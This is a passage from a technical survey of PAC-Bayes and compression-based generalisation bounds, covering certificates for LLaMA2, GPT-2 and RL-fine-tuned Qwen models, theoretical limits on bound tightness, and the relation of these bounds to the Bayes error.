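| GPT-2, 124 million | rounding after training | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | rounding after training | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | rounding after training | 10.47 | 89.5% |
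| LLaMA2-7B | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2 bits per weight | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 2 bits per weight | 6.14 | 56.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B, but the error rates next to it belong to the version fine-tuned for chat.)

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people used in practice. They required no change to the training procedure, and the rounded GPT-2 wrote coherent text. Lotfi and colleagues did not know which data Meta had used to train LLaMA2, but the bound holds simultaneously for every model the code can represent, so it is valid whether or not that data overlapped with Amber.

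A rough calculation shows where the LLaMA2 numbers come from. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes 14 billion bits, or 9.7 billion nats. Dividing by 2.4 trillion, twice the number of tokens, and taking the square root gives 0.064. Multiplying this by Δ, which is 18.1 bits for α = 0.1 and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, gives a penalty of about 1.2 bits. Adding the training loss of about 3 bits gives nearly the whole bound. The 70-billion-weight model has a training loss a few tenths of a bit lower, but its penalty is √10 times as large, or about 3.6 bits, so its bound is higher.

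The bounds rank the models in the wrong order. Larger GPT-2 models do better on other tasks, and larger LLaMA2 models have a lower training loss, but their bounds are worse. Using more bits per weight also makes the bounds worse. At 4 bits per weight, the bound for LLaMA2-70B is 7.33 bits.

The chat versions of LLaMA2 also had slightly worse bounds, for example 4.54 bits instead of 4.28 for the smallest model. The difference probably comes from the training loss, since both versions have the same number of weights at the same precision. The chat model predicts web text less well, on both training and unseen tokens. Lotfi and colleagues concluded instead that fine-tuning for dialogue harms generalisation on next-token prediction.

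Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains to find out how much language the bounds capture. A Markov chain is a table of how often each token follows the previous k tokens. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 that could see only the last k tokens and computed bounds, in bits, for both kinds of model.

| Tokens of context | Bound for rounded GPT-2 | Bound for Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
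| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The tables for longer contexts are so large that their bounds become vacuous. GPT-2 has much better bounds than the tables from two tokens of context onwards. But its bound falls by only 0.3 bits when the context grows from 4 tokens to 1,024, so the bound reflects very little of what GPT-2 learns from long passages. The SubLoRA model's bound of 10.49 bits is no better than that of the table that uses one previous token.

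Token-level bounds suit some tasks better than they suit ordinary text. To design an antibody, biologists often start from a known sequence of amino acids and change individual positions, so a guarantee about fresh tokens in known contexts is close to what they need. Random guessing over a vocabulary of 29 tokens gives a loss of 4.86 bits per token. Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds between 1.62 and 2.41 bits for antibody models with 94 to 377 million weights. The smallest model had the lowest bound, although its validation loss was slightly higher than that of the largest.

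Another approach counts the features a model uses instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, for which random guessing gives 17.97. The GPT-2 bound is barely non-vacuous and about twice the one Lotfi and colleagues got by rounding the weights. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

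### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it allows for losses that jump between 0 and 18 bits. Real losses vary much less around the value expected under the model's own predictions. Finzi and colleagues derived an inequality that is tighter when this variation is small. It resembles the empirical-Bernstein bounds in the third section but also holds for dependent tokens.

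For the k-th token, let ℓ be the model's actual loss and e its expected loss if we drew the token again from the true distribution. Let y be the loss that the model itself expects, which is the average loss under its own predicted probabilities. We can compute y from the preceding text, while e is unknown. For a fixed t > 0, consider the factor

exp( t(e − ℓ) − v(t(y − ℓ)) ), where v(x) = x − log(1 + x).

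The function v makes the exponential simplify. Given the preceding text, the factor's mean is (1 − μ)·exp(μ) with μ = t(e − y), and this is never above 1. The product of the factors for all tokens therefore behaves like the gambler's wealth in the coin-betting bound, and Ville's inequality applies in the same way. Taking logarithms and dividing by t and by the number of tokens n gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

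average of (e − ℓ) ≤ (1/t)·[ log(1/δ)/n + average of v(t(y − ℓ)) ].

For small x, v(x) is about x²/2. The last term is therefore small if the model's losses are usually close to what the model expected. The value of t has to be fixed in advance and below 1/Δ, so Finzi and colleagues try 1,000 values and apply the union bound. Dividing δ among all models according to their code length then leads to

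average of (e − ℓ) ≤ Δ·C + Σ·√C.

C is the size of the compressed model in nats per training token, plus a negligible term for δ and the 1,000 values of t. Σ measures the variation of the loss. Azuma's inequality multiplies the large range Δ by √(C/2). This bound multiplies Δ by C, which is much smaller when C is well below 1, and multiplies only Σ by √C. For C = 1/9 and a range of 11 nats, Azuma's penalty is 2.6 nats, while the Δ·C term in this bound is 1.2 nats.

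To get the full bound, Finzi and colleagues add the extra loss from smoothing, choose the best α in advance (about C/(1 + C)) and round the model's weights to b bits each. With N weights and D training tokens, C is about (N/D)·b·log 2. The bound on the smoothed and rounded model's loss, in nats, is the original model's training loss plus four terms. They estimate these terms for a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, which makes C about 1/9.

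| Term | Meaning | Estimate (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| C·log V | code length times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| √(2C) | cost of smoothing | 0.47 |
| Rounding gap | training loss of the rounded model minus that of the original | 0.10 |
| Σ·√C | variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Random guessing gives a loss of 11 nats, so the bound is clearly non-vacuous, but the generalisation gap it allows is almost as large as the training loss.

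The bound is much tighter when there are more tokens per weight. LLaMA2-7B with the Amber dataset has about 170. For its 2-bit weights, this formula gives a gap of about 0.24 nats, or 0.34 bits, plus the rounding gap, compared with 1.2 bits from the calculation with Azuma's inequality above. The guarantee still covers only fresh tokens in training contexts, as Finzi and colleagues point out.

### What happens as models grow

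The ratio of 20 tokens per weight comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. The best division keeps this ratio roughly constant as models grow, so C also stays roughly constant if the number of bits per weight does not change. The gap can then shrink only through the other quantities in the bound.

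Finzi and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models whose training data and many intermediate versions are public. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. For each size, they took the version trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded its weights to 4 bits. They interpolated the results for the two smallest models and left out the largest because it did not round properly.

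The gap shrank only a little with scale. The fitted curve for the variation of the loss, 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), falls from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.31 at 7 billion. At 4 bits per weight, C is 0.14, so this term of the bound falls from about 0.28 to 0.12 nats. The rounding gap also shrank, but C·log V and the smoothing penalty add up to about 2.0 nats at every size. The total bound improved with scale mostly because the training loss fell.

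The constant terms would also shrink if larger models contained less information per weight. One way to estimate this information is to consider a sender who transmits the training data, compressing each token with the model as it stands at that point in training. The receiver trains an identical copy along the way and ends up with both the data and the final model. This message is longer than one compressed with the final model throughout. The difference, which equals the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, is an estimate of how much information the final model has absorbed from the data.

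For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly like the square root of the number of weights. If the trend continues, the estimate becomes smaller than the 4-bit file at around 20 to 30 billion weights, and for models with fewer weights it gives looser bounds than rounding does. The estimate may also understate the information in a model, because the training data might have a shorter description given the final model than the one the calculation uses. Bounds that rely on it are therefore extrapolations and are not guaranteed to hold.

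### Certifying reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a prompt, and a program checks the answer, for example by running code against tests. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on a model with billions of weights.

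The compression bound needs a fixed loss for each pair of model and example, but a language model's answer to a given prompt is random because the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. The model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities through the softmax function. We can sample from the same probabilities by dividing each score by the sampling temperature, adding independent Gumbel noise to each result, and taking the token with the highest total. We can generate the noise as −log(−log U), with U uniform between 0 and 1.

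The noise distribution is the same for every model, so we can draw all the noise in advance and treat it as part of the example. Given a prompt and its noise, each model produces one definite answer with one definite reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, m prompts and s sampled answers per prompt, the bound is a lower limit on the expected reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the code,

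expected reward ≥ average training reward − (1 + 1/√s)·√( (len·log 2 + 2·log(len) + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ),

where len is the length of the compressed model in bits. The 1/√s covers the randomness of the answers, and the rest covers the choice of prompts.

The mathematics dataset has 456,285 prompts. With 64 answers per prompt, δ = 0.05 and a code of 2,600 bits, the numerator is 1,802 + 16 + 4 = 1,822 nats, and the square root is 0.0447. Multiplying by 1.125 gives 0.050, so the guaranteed accuracy is 5 percentage points below the accuracy on the training prompts. With a single answer per prompt, the gap would be 8.9 points.

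### A model update of less than one kilobyte

A code of a few thousand bits leaves no room for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The bound does not depend on how we found the model, though, so Zhu and colleagues first train a large update and then transfer what it has learned to a tiny one:

1. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, and train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with a LoRA update of rank 64.
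2. They give a second copy of Qwen3.5-4B, the "student", a much smaller update called TinyLoRA. In each of 249 weight matrices, TinyLoRA can only mix 16 fixed random changes within the matrix's 16 strongest directions. This leaves 3,984 trainable numbers.
3. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation. It gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer.
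4. They round the 3,984 numbers to five shared values and compress the list.

The decoder can rebuild the random changes from a seed and the directions from the original weights, so neither adds to the code. In practice, the codes were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long, rather than 2,600. Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them, which lowers the guarantee by a further 2.2 points. The table shows what their formula gives for each dataset.

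| Task | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Penalty for code and sampled answers (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

These totals agree with the reported results, where the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was also 9–51% above the accuracy of the original Qwen3.5-4B, so the student must have learned something that carries over to new prompts. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, at least for database queries, where the checker rejects answers without the required markers.

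Distillation was important for this result. Training the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning instead lowered the bound by 15% on average. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA update on the same model was too long to give a non-vacuous bound.

### What is certified, and what the base model contributes

The certificate covers the student with the rounded update, but not the more accurate teacher. The student kept 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, so certification lowers accuracy, and there is also a gap between the bound and the measured accuracy.

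The 4 billion weights of Qwen3.5-4B add nothing to the code length because they are part of the decoder. In PAC-Bayes terms, they define the prior. Most of the student's ability in mathematics or programming comes from these weights. The bound covers only the last step, from a capable model to a slightly better one, and does not explain how pretraining produced that ability.

As with CLIP in the previous section, the certificate is valid only if pretraining did not use the prompts on which the bound is computed, and this is hard to verify. Some of the prompts come from public collections years older than Qwen3.5, such as the MMLU exam questions from 2021, and could have been in its pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues do not include this in their list of limitations.

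A held-out test would be simpler and tighter. If Zhu and colleagues had kept 4,096 mathematics prompts out of training, less than 1% of the total, the guarantee would have been about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy. It would also have applied to the teacher. They use this kind of bound for prompts from a different domain, where it needs no code-length term because the model did not train on them. Of the 12 pairs of training and test domains, nine had a guarantee above the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, but training on database queries gave a guarantee for mathematics 4 points below the original model's accuracy.

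The bound also depends on a good prior when developers change only a model's instructions. A uniform prior over 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 adds 1,082 nats to the complexity term. With 200 examples, the penalty is about 1.6, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which can tighten the bound if they reflect the structure of the data.

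Deployed models are much larger than the ones in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues mention Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many weights as the model they certified. The code need not grow in proportion, because TinyLoRA uses 16 numbers per weight matrix, whatever the matrix's size. But nobody has shown that such a small update can capture most of the gains from reinforcement learning in a model that large. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It extends to models that use tools over several turns if the tools behave predictably or their randomness follows a fixed distribution, but not if the tools are live services that change between training and use.

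## What limits how tight a PAC-Bayes bound can be?

The bounds in the previous sections were loose unless the prior already contained most of what the model had learned. Several theorems show that better proofs cannot remove all of this looseness.

### How much prior mass must lie on good predictors

Picard-Weibel and colleagues studied bounds that depend on the posterior only through the Gibbs predictor's training error and a divergence from the prior, and that increase with both. These include the square-root, binary-KL and Catoni bounds, as well as bounds that use the Rényi or χ² divergence. They do not include empirical-Bernstein and coin-betting bounds, which also depend on how much the losses vary.

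For every bound of this kind, the lowest value that any posterior can reach depends only on how the prior spreads its probability over levels of training error. Redistributing a posterior's probability among predictors with the same training error, in proportion to their prior probabilities, leaves the Gibbs predictor's training error unchanged and, by Jensen's inequality, cannot increase the KL divergence from the prior. The best posterior therefore keeps the prior's relative probabilities among predictors with equal training error, as the Gibbs posterior does. Its KL divergence from the prior is then a divergence between two distributions over a single number, the training error, regardless of how many weights the network has.

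Picard-Weibel and colleagues think this may partly explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not see the KL divergence grow with network size. The larger networks had lower errors under their trained priors, so there was less error to remove by moving the posterior away from the prior.

The result also covers random labels. If the prior gives each level of training error the same probability for real and random labels, the best bound is the same for both, and therefore vacuous for both. A useful bound needs a prior under which low training error is more likely when the labels have a pattern than when they are random.

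We can calculate how much prior mass a given certificate requires. For the bound with λ from the second section, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues call Catoni's bound, the Gibbs posterior gives the lowest value,

−λ·log Z + λ·log(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ), where Z = E_P[ exp(−r(f)/λ) ].

If this value is to be at most G, then log Z has to be at least −G/λ + 1/(8nλ²) + log(1/δ). That expression is smallest at λ = 1/(4nG), so whatever λ we use,

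Z ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ.

For a certificate of 1.5% on 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Z is the average over the prior of a quantity that equals 1 for a perfect predictor and, at this λ, is below 10⁻¹⁵ for a predictor with a training error of 1%. The prior therefore needs to put about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its mass on very good predictors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a slightly weaker statement for every λ, that the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on predictors with a training error below about 1.65%.

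A prior that contains no information about the task gives far less probability than this to accurate predictors. A model that labels each MNIST image at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting an error under 1.65%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also consider a much more generous prior, which already groups the images perfectly into equally large clusters, each containing a single digit, and only has to guess the labels. With ten clusters and each label used once, the correct labelling has probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With 20 clusters labelled independently, it has probability 10⁻²⁰, which is too small.

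However, the required mass depends heavily on which inequality the bound uses, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose at low error rates. The table shows the bounds for these priors when the posterior puts all its weight on the correct labelling, so the training error is zero. The second-to-last column uses the best λ, and the last column inverts the binary KL divergence.

| Prior | Mass on the correct labelling | KL divergence (nats) | Bound with λ | Binary KL, inverted |
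|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labelling known | 1 | 0 | 0.53% | 0.02% |
| 10 clusters, each label once | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 1.24% | 0.04% |
| 20 clusters | 10⁻²⁰ | 46 | 2.03% | 0.09% |
| 100 clusters | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 4.4% | 0.40% |
| 400 clusters | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 921 | 8.8% | 1.54% |

With the inverted bound, a posterior without training errors can have a KL divergence of up to 897 nats and still get a risk certificate of 1.5%, so the prior needs a mass of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on perfect predictors, instead of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less mass, but do not calculate how much less. The threshold of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² is therefore specific to one loose bound. Their more general result, that only the prior's distribution over training errors matters, also holds for the binary-KL bound.

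### A learnable problem with an unbounded KL divergence

A threshold on the whole numbers, which labels every number up to k negative and every larger number positive, is one of the simplest rules to learn. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any algorithm that returns a threshold consistent with its sample to achieve an error below 25% with 99% confidence, no matter how large the numbers can be.

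Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that a PAC-Bayes analysis cannot establish that one-dimensional threshold classifiers are learnable. For every learning algorithm, sample size m and number N, there is a distribution of examples labelled by a threshold on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the posterior has a true risk above 1/4 or its KL divergence from the prior is above N. This is true for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

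The proof starts with inputs spread uniformly over a long list of numbers and a true threshold in the middle. Suppose the posterior's probability of answering "positive" at x depends only on the sample's labels and on how x ranks among the m sample points. If the algorithm has learned anything, this probability is higher to the right of the threshold than to the left. Since it can change only at sample points, it must jump by an amount of order 1/m at one of them. Moving that point moves the jump, so the posterior contains information about where the point lies. With enough predictors drawn from the posterior, binary search can find the jump.

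The point could be in any of L places, where L is huge, and a fixed prior cannot give much probability to all of them. For many of these places, the KL divergence is therefore at least of order log(L)/m², apart from a smaller factor, so it grows without limit as L increases.

An arbitrary algorithm might depend on the numbers themselves as well as their order. To handle this, the proof uses Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure. If the list is long enough, it contains a large subset on which the algorithm behaves almost as if only the order mattered.

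Which input distribution is difficult depends on the algorithm. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can pick a finite set of about 1/ε thresholds such that every threshold agrees with one in the set on all but a fraction ε/2 of inputs. A uniform prior over this set keeps the KL divergence at about log(1/ε).

The theorem also has little effect on data stored in a computer. It implies that the sample must grow with the number of possible inputs, but only as its iterated logarithm, which is the number of times we must take a logarithm to get down to 1. For 64-bit numbers, the iterated logarithm is 5. Livni and Moran call this weak dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. A uniform prior over all 64-bit thresholds gives a KL divergence of only 44 nats. With that prior, 10,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the inverted bound on the error rate is 0.5%.

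The theorem in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) concerns the KL divergence itself, so a sharper inequality does not remove the limitation. NeurIPS's meta-review mentions the objection that the paper analysed a bound far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound, the binary-KL version, can fail too. The theorem applies to any class that contains thresholds, such as linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to every class with an infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time and some predictor in the class fits them all.

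### A prior conditioned on twice the data

Livni and Moran assume that the prior does not depend on the sample. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) avoid the problem by relaxing this assumption in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*. They pair each of the n training examples with an example from an imagined second sample, called a ghost sample. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example.

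The proof still works because, once we fix the pairs, a fair coin toss decides which member of each pair we train on. The difference between any fixed predictor's errors on the two samples is then a sum of n independent terms with mean zero. The prior does not depend on the coin tosses, so the change of measure applies as before. Averaging over the ghost sample turns the error on that sample into the true risk.

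A threshold can divide 2n numbers in at most 2n + 1 ways, so the prior only has to cover that many thresholds. Grünwald and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most log(2n), which is 9.9 nats for 10,000 examples, however large the numbers can be. For a class with VC dimension d, the KL divergence is at most d·log(2n) if the algorithm uses a suitable rule to choose among equally good predictors.

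This closes the theoretical gap, but the bound is numerically weak. The version that holds with probability 1 − δ includes the term 24·log(1/δ)/(η√n), where η is at most 0.139. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this term alone is above 5. For large networks, d·log(2n) is also far greater than n, as in the VC bounds of the first section.

Conditioning on the pairs has another advantage for neural networks. Given the n pairs, a deterministic algorithm can return at most 2ⁿ different networks, so the prior can cover all of them. The KL divergence is then finite even for a single network with continuous weights, and is at most 0.69 nats per example. A divergence that large is still too much for a useful bound, so the bound is only useful if the algorithm returns similar networks for most of the 2ⁿ possible samples.

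### Bounds that hold for many predictors at once

A uniform-convergence bound holds for every predictor in some set at once. Shrinking the set to the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical samples can tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even the tighter bound may not explain generalisation.

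Their main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have one component that determines the label and many components of Gaussian noise. Gradient descent finds a classifier that does well on new data. But reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives an equally typical sample, and the same classifier gets almost all of it wrong. A bound that holds for all returned classifiers and nearly all typical samples has to cover this combination, so it is close to 100% even though the true risk is small.

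*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) points out that this proof is limited to uniform convergence, a single neuron, Gaussian data and a specific training algorithm. It is less clear how far the proof affects PAC-Bayes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) counts the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy and of Zhou and colleagues as uniform-convergence bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds do hold for all posteriors at once. But their penalty depends on the posterior, and a Gibbs predictor with noisy weights need not fail on the reversed sample as the original classifier does.

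According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Negrea and colleagues (2020) and Bartlett and colleagues (2020) recovered uniform convergence in similar settings, but only by studying a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem. The Gibbs predictor is also a kind of surrogate, like those in the disagreement bounds of the fourth section.

### Why no bound is tight for every distribution

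Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution. They prove that no such bound exists when the hypothesis class is too rich for the sample size.

Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and suppose that every labelling is equally likely to be the true one. The sample contains n ≤ d/2 examples, so it leaves the labels of at least half of the inputs unknown. Now suppose that an algorithm returns a predictor h that fits the sample, and compare two explanations:

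- The algorithm returns h whenever h fits the sample, and h happens to be the true labelling. The true risk is zero.
- The algorithm picked h at random from all labellings that fit the sample. On the unseen inputs h is wrong half the time, so the true risk is about 25% or more.

A formula that uses only h and the sample gives the same number in both cases, so it must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that every such formula is off by this much about half the time in at least one of the two cases.

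The theorem applies to a PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior because the bound uses only the posterior, the sample and the prior. A valid bound has to cover the second case, so it is usually too high in the first. The prior can make the bound tight for some labellings by giving them more weight, but this leaves less weight for the others. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness and some compression bounds, though they note that other researchers may reasonably disagree.

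A prior trained on part of the data avoids the problem because the bound also uses the information about which examples shaped the prior. The remaining examples can then test whether the prior's predictors are any good. Gastpar and colleagues exclude validation sets from their question for a similar reason, because a validation set measures the risk after training and gives little insight into why the algorithm generalised.

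Gastpar and colleagues show that giving a formula a full description of the algorithm does not, in general, make it tighter if the algorithm learns well. For example, suppose each rule says whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an even number of ones, and the sample has fewer examples than bits. Many rules fit the sample, so the algorithm needs a preference for some of them. If a preferred rule fits, the algorithm returns it. The true risk is zero if that is the true rule, and 50% if the true rule is a different one that agrees with it on the sample. For any formula, there is a true rule for which it misses the true risk of such an algorithm by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%. In a version with 11 labels, it misses by about 45 points at least 40% of the time, while tossing a coin to choose between the two possible risks would miss half the time.

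These rules are artificial, although neural networks can represent them and some networks provably learn some of them. The argument also requires that samples from the preferred rules look like samples from the others. If an algorithm can find its preferred rule from half of the examples, errors on the other half will usually reveal a wrong choice, and the theorem no longer applies.

A bound can still be tight for a particular algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state for which distributions or algorithms they expect a bound to be tight. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the choice of prior partly specifies this.

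### How much each source of slack contributes

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an untrained prior and obtained a certificate of 21.65%, against a test error of 5.13%. The certificate and the KL divergence of about 6,200 nats imply a training error of about 5.3%. If the KL divergence were zero, inversion would give a bound of about 5.8%. The inequality and the finite sample therefore account for about half a percentage point of the gap between training error and certificate, and the KL divergence for about 16 points. The square-root form would have given a bound of about 28%, so the certificate already includes most of the gain available from a better inequality.

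Replacing the KL divergence with a distance between predictors does not necessarily help either. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and we extend a guarantee for one starting predictor to all others by adding 2L times the distance. Moving away from the starting predictor lowers the training error by at most L per unit but adds 2L per unit to the bound, so the bound can only get worse. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that a recent bound based on the Wasserstein distance has the same problem.

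The 16 points come partly from the prior and partly from the restriction to Gaussian posteriors with independent weights. The theorem about prior mass concerns the best posterior of any shape, and a Gaussian can do no better. A certificate of 1.5% allows at most 897 nats, about a seventh of the measured 6,200, but this comparison does not show how much mass the prior puts on good networks, because the Gaussian posterior may have missed most of it.

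Zhang and Louis provide some evidence that the posterior family strongly affects how tight a bound can be. They computed a bound that does not require a Gaussian posterior, using the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. For a ResNet-50, this bound was close to the test error, ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, and rose when they corrupted more labels. A common PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave almost the same values for all three datasets. However, they estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, a model of random functions that approximates a very wide network. This approximation leaves out the features that a network learns in training, so their bound is not a guarantee for the trained ResNet-50.

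Picard-Weibel and colleagues are more pessimistic about untrained priors. They note that an infinitely wide, fully connected network with random Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process whose output stops depending on the input as the number of layers grows. Such a prior would give a loose or vacuous bound with any posterior. The two results concern different architectures, so how much of the slack comes from the prior probably depends on the network.

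Training the prior on half of the data reduced the MNIST risk bound to 1.55%, so a better prior can remove almost all of the gap between the bound and the true risk. But even the ideal prior for a distribution does not generally bring the KL divergence to zero, and Livni and Moran's theorem implies that the divergence can remain arbitrarily large for threshold classifiers.

In such a calculation, the KL divergence already includes the effect of requiring the bound to hold for every distribution. We could weaken this requirement by assuming something about the data. For threshold classifiers, knowing the input distribution reduces the KL divergence from an unbounded quantity to about log(1/ε), but the bound then holds only if the assumed distribution is correct.

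## How does a PAC-Bayes bound relate to the Bayes error?

The Bayes error is the lowest true risk that any predictor could have on a given data distribution. It is above zero when, for example, patients with identical test results can have different diseases, because any predictor that sees only the test results will be wrong about some of them. A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the Bayes error but no lower limit, so the bound alone cannot show how much further the risk could be reduced.

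### The Bayes classifier

Take a problem with two labels, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. A predictor that answers 1 on x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes classifier always gives the more probable label, so its error rate, the Bayes error, is

R* = E[ min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) ].

If η is 0.95 on half of the inputs and 0.7 on the other half, the Bayes error is (0.05 + 0.30)/2 = 17.5%. With more than two classes, the Bayes error is 1 minus the average probability of the most probable label.

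The Bayes error depends on the data, not the model. It can fall if we measure more about each input. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) expect it to be low for photographs and higher for medical images, on which even specialists disagree. They mention a network with a test error of 0.21% on MNIST, so the Bayes error for MNIST is probably no higher than about 0.21%.

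The "Bayes" in "PAC-Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior over predictors, whereas the Bayes error is defined using η, a probability of labels. A PAC-Bayes posterior can be far from the Bayes classifier, and in many PAC-Bayes papers "Bayes classifier" means only the majority vote of the posterior.

### What a certificate leaves open

Let g be the predictor with the lowest true risk in the class we are using. The true risk of a Gibbs predictor then splits into

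R(Q) = R* + [R(g) − R*] + [R(Q) − R(g)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises because the class may not contain the Bayes classifier. The second is the estimation error, which arises because we choose the posterior using a finite sample. Imperfect optimisation and the randomness of the Gibbs predictor also add to the estimation error.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is positive between 0.4 and 0.6 and negative elsewhere, but one label in ten is flipped at random. If the class contains only rules of the form "positive if x is below some threshold", the best rule calls everything negative. It is wrong on 90% of the middle fifth and 10% of the rest, so its risk is 26%. If we learn a threshold with a true risk of 28%, the Bayes error accounts for 10 points, the approximation error for 16 and the estimation error for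 2. More data could remove only the estimation error, while a richer class could remove the approximation error.

A certificate bounds the sum of these parts but does not show how the total divides among them. Since no part is negative, a certificate for any predictor is also an upper bound on the Bayes error. Alquier points out that a certificate of 12% at 99% confidence leaves open whether more data would lower the error or whether 12% is the best this set of predictors can do. A predictor with this certificate may already be almost optimal if a random 11% of the labels are flipped, whereas the whole 12% might be avoidable if the labels contain no noise. The certificate would be the same in both cases if the training error, the KL divergence and n were the same.

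For a small class of predictors, the sample can give a lower limit on the best true risk in the class. The union bound also works in the other direction, so with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the M predictors has a true risk more than √(log(M/δ)/(2n)) below its training error. With a million predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 2.9 percentage points. If the lowest training error is 11%, the best predictor in the class therefore has a true risk of at least 8.1%. But a predictor outside the class could still have zero risk. For a neural network that can fit any labels, the lowest training error is zero, so this method gives no useful lower limit even for the class.

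### An example with 10% label noise

Suppose a rule determines the label of every input, but 10% of the labels, in both the sample and future data, are flipped at random. Then η is 0.1 or 0.9 for every input, and the Bayes error is 10%. The sample has 10,000 examples, and δ is 0.05.

Consider a posterior that fits every training label, including the flipped ones. Its training error is zero and its true risk is at least 10%. Inverting the binary KL divergence gives a valid bound only if

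log(1/0.9) ≤ kl(0‖R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The left-hand side is 0.10536, and log(2√n/δ) is 8.3 nats, so KL(Q‖P) must be at least 1,053.6 − 8.3 ≈ 1,045 nats whenever the bound holds. This applies to every prior fixed in advance, even one chosen with knowledge of the clean rule. Fitting only half of the noise, for a training error of 5%, requires at least 159 nats. If the labels were fair coin tosses, fitting all of them would require at least 6,923 nats.

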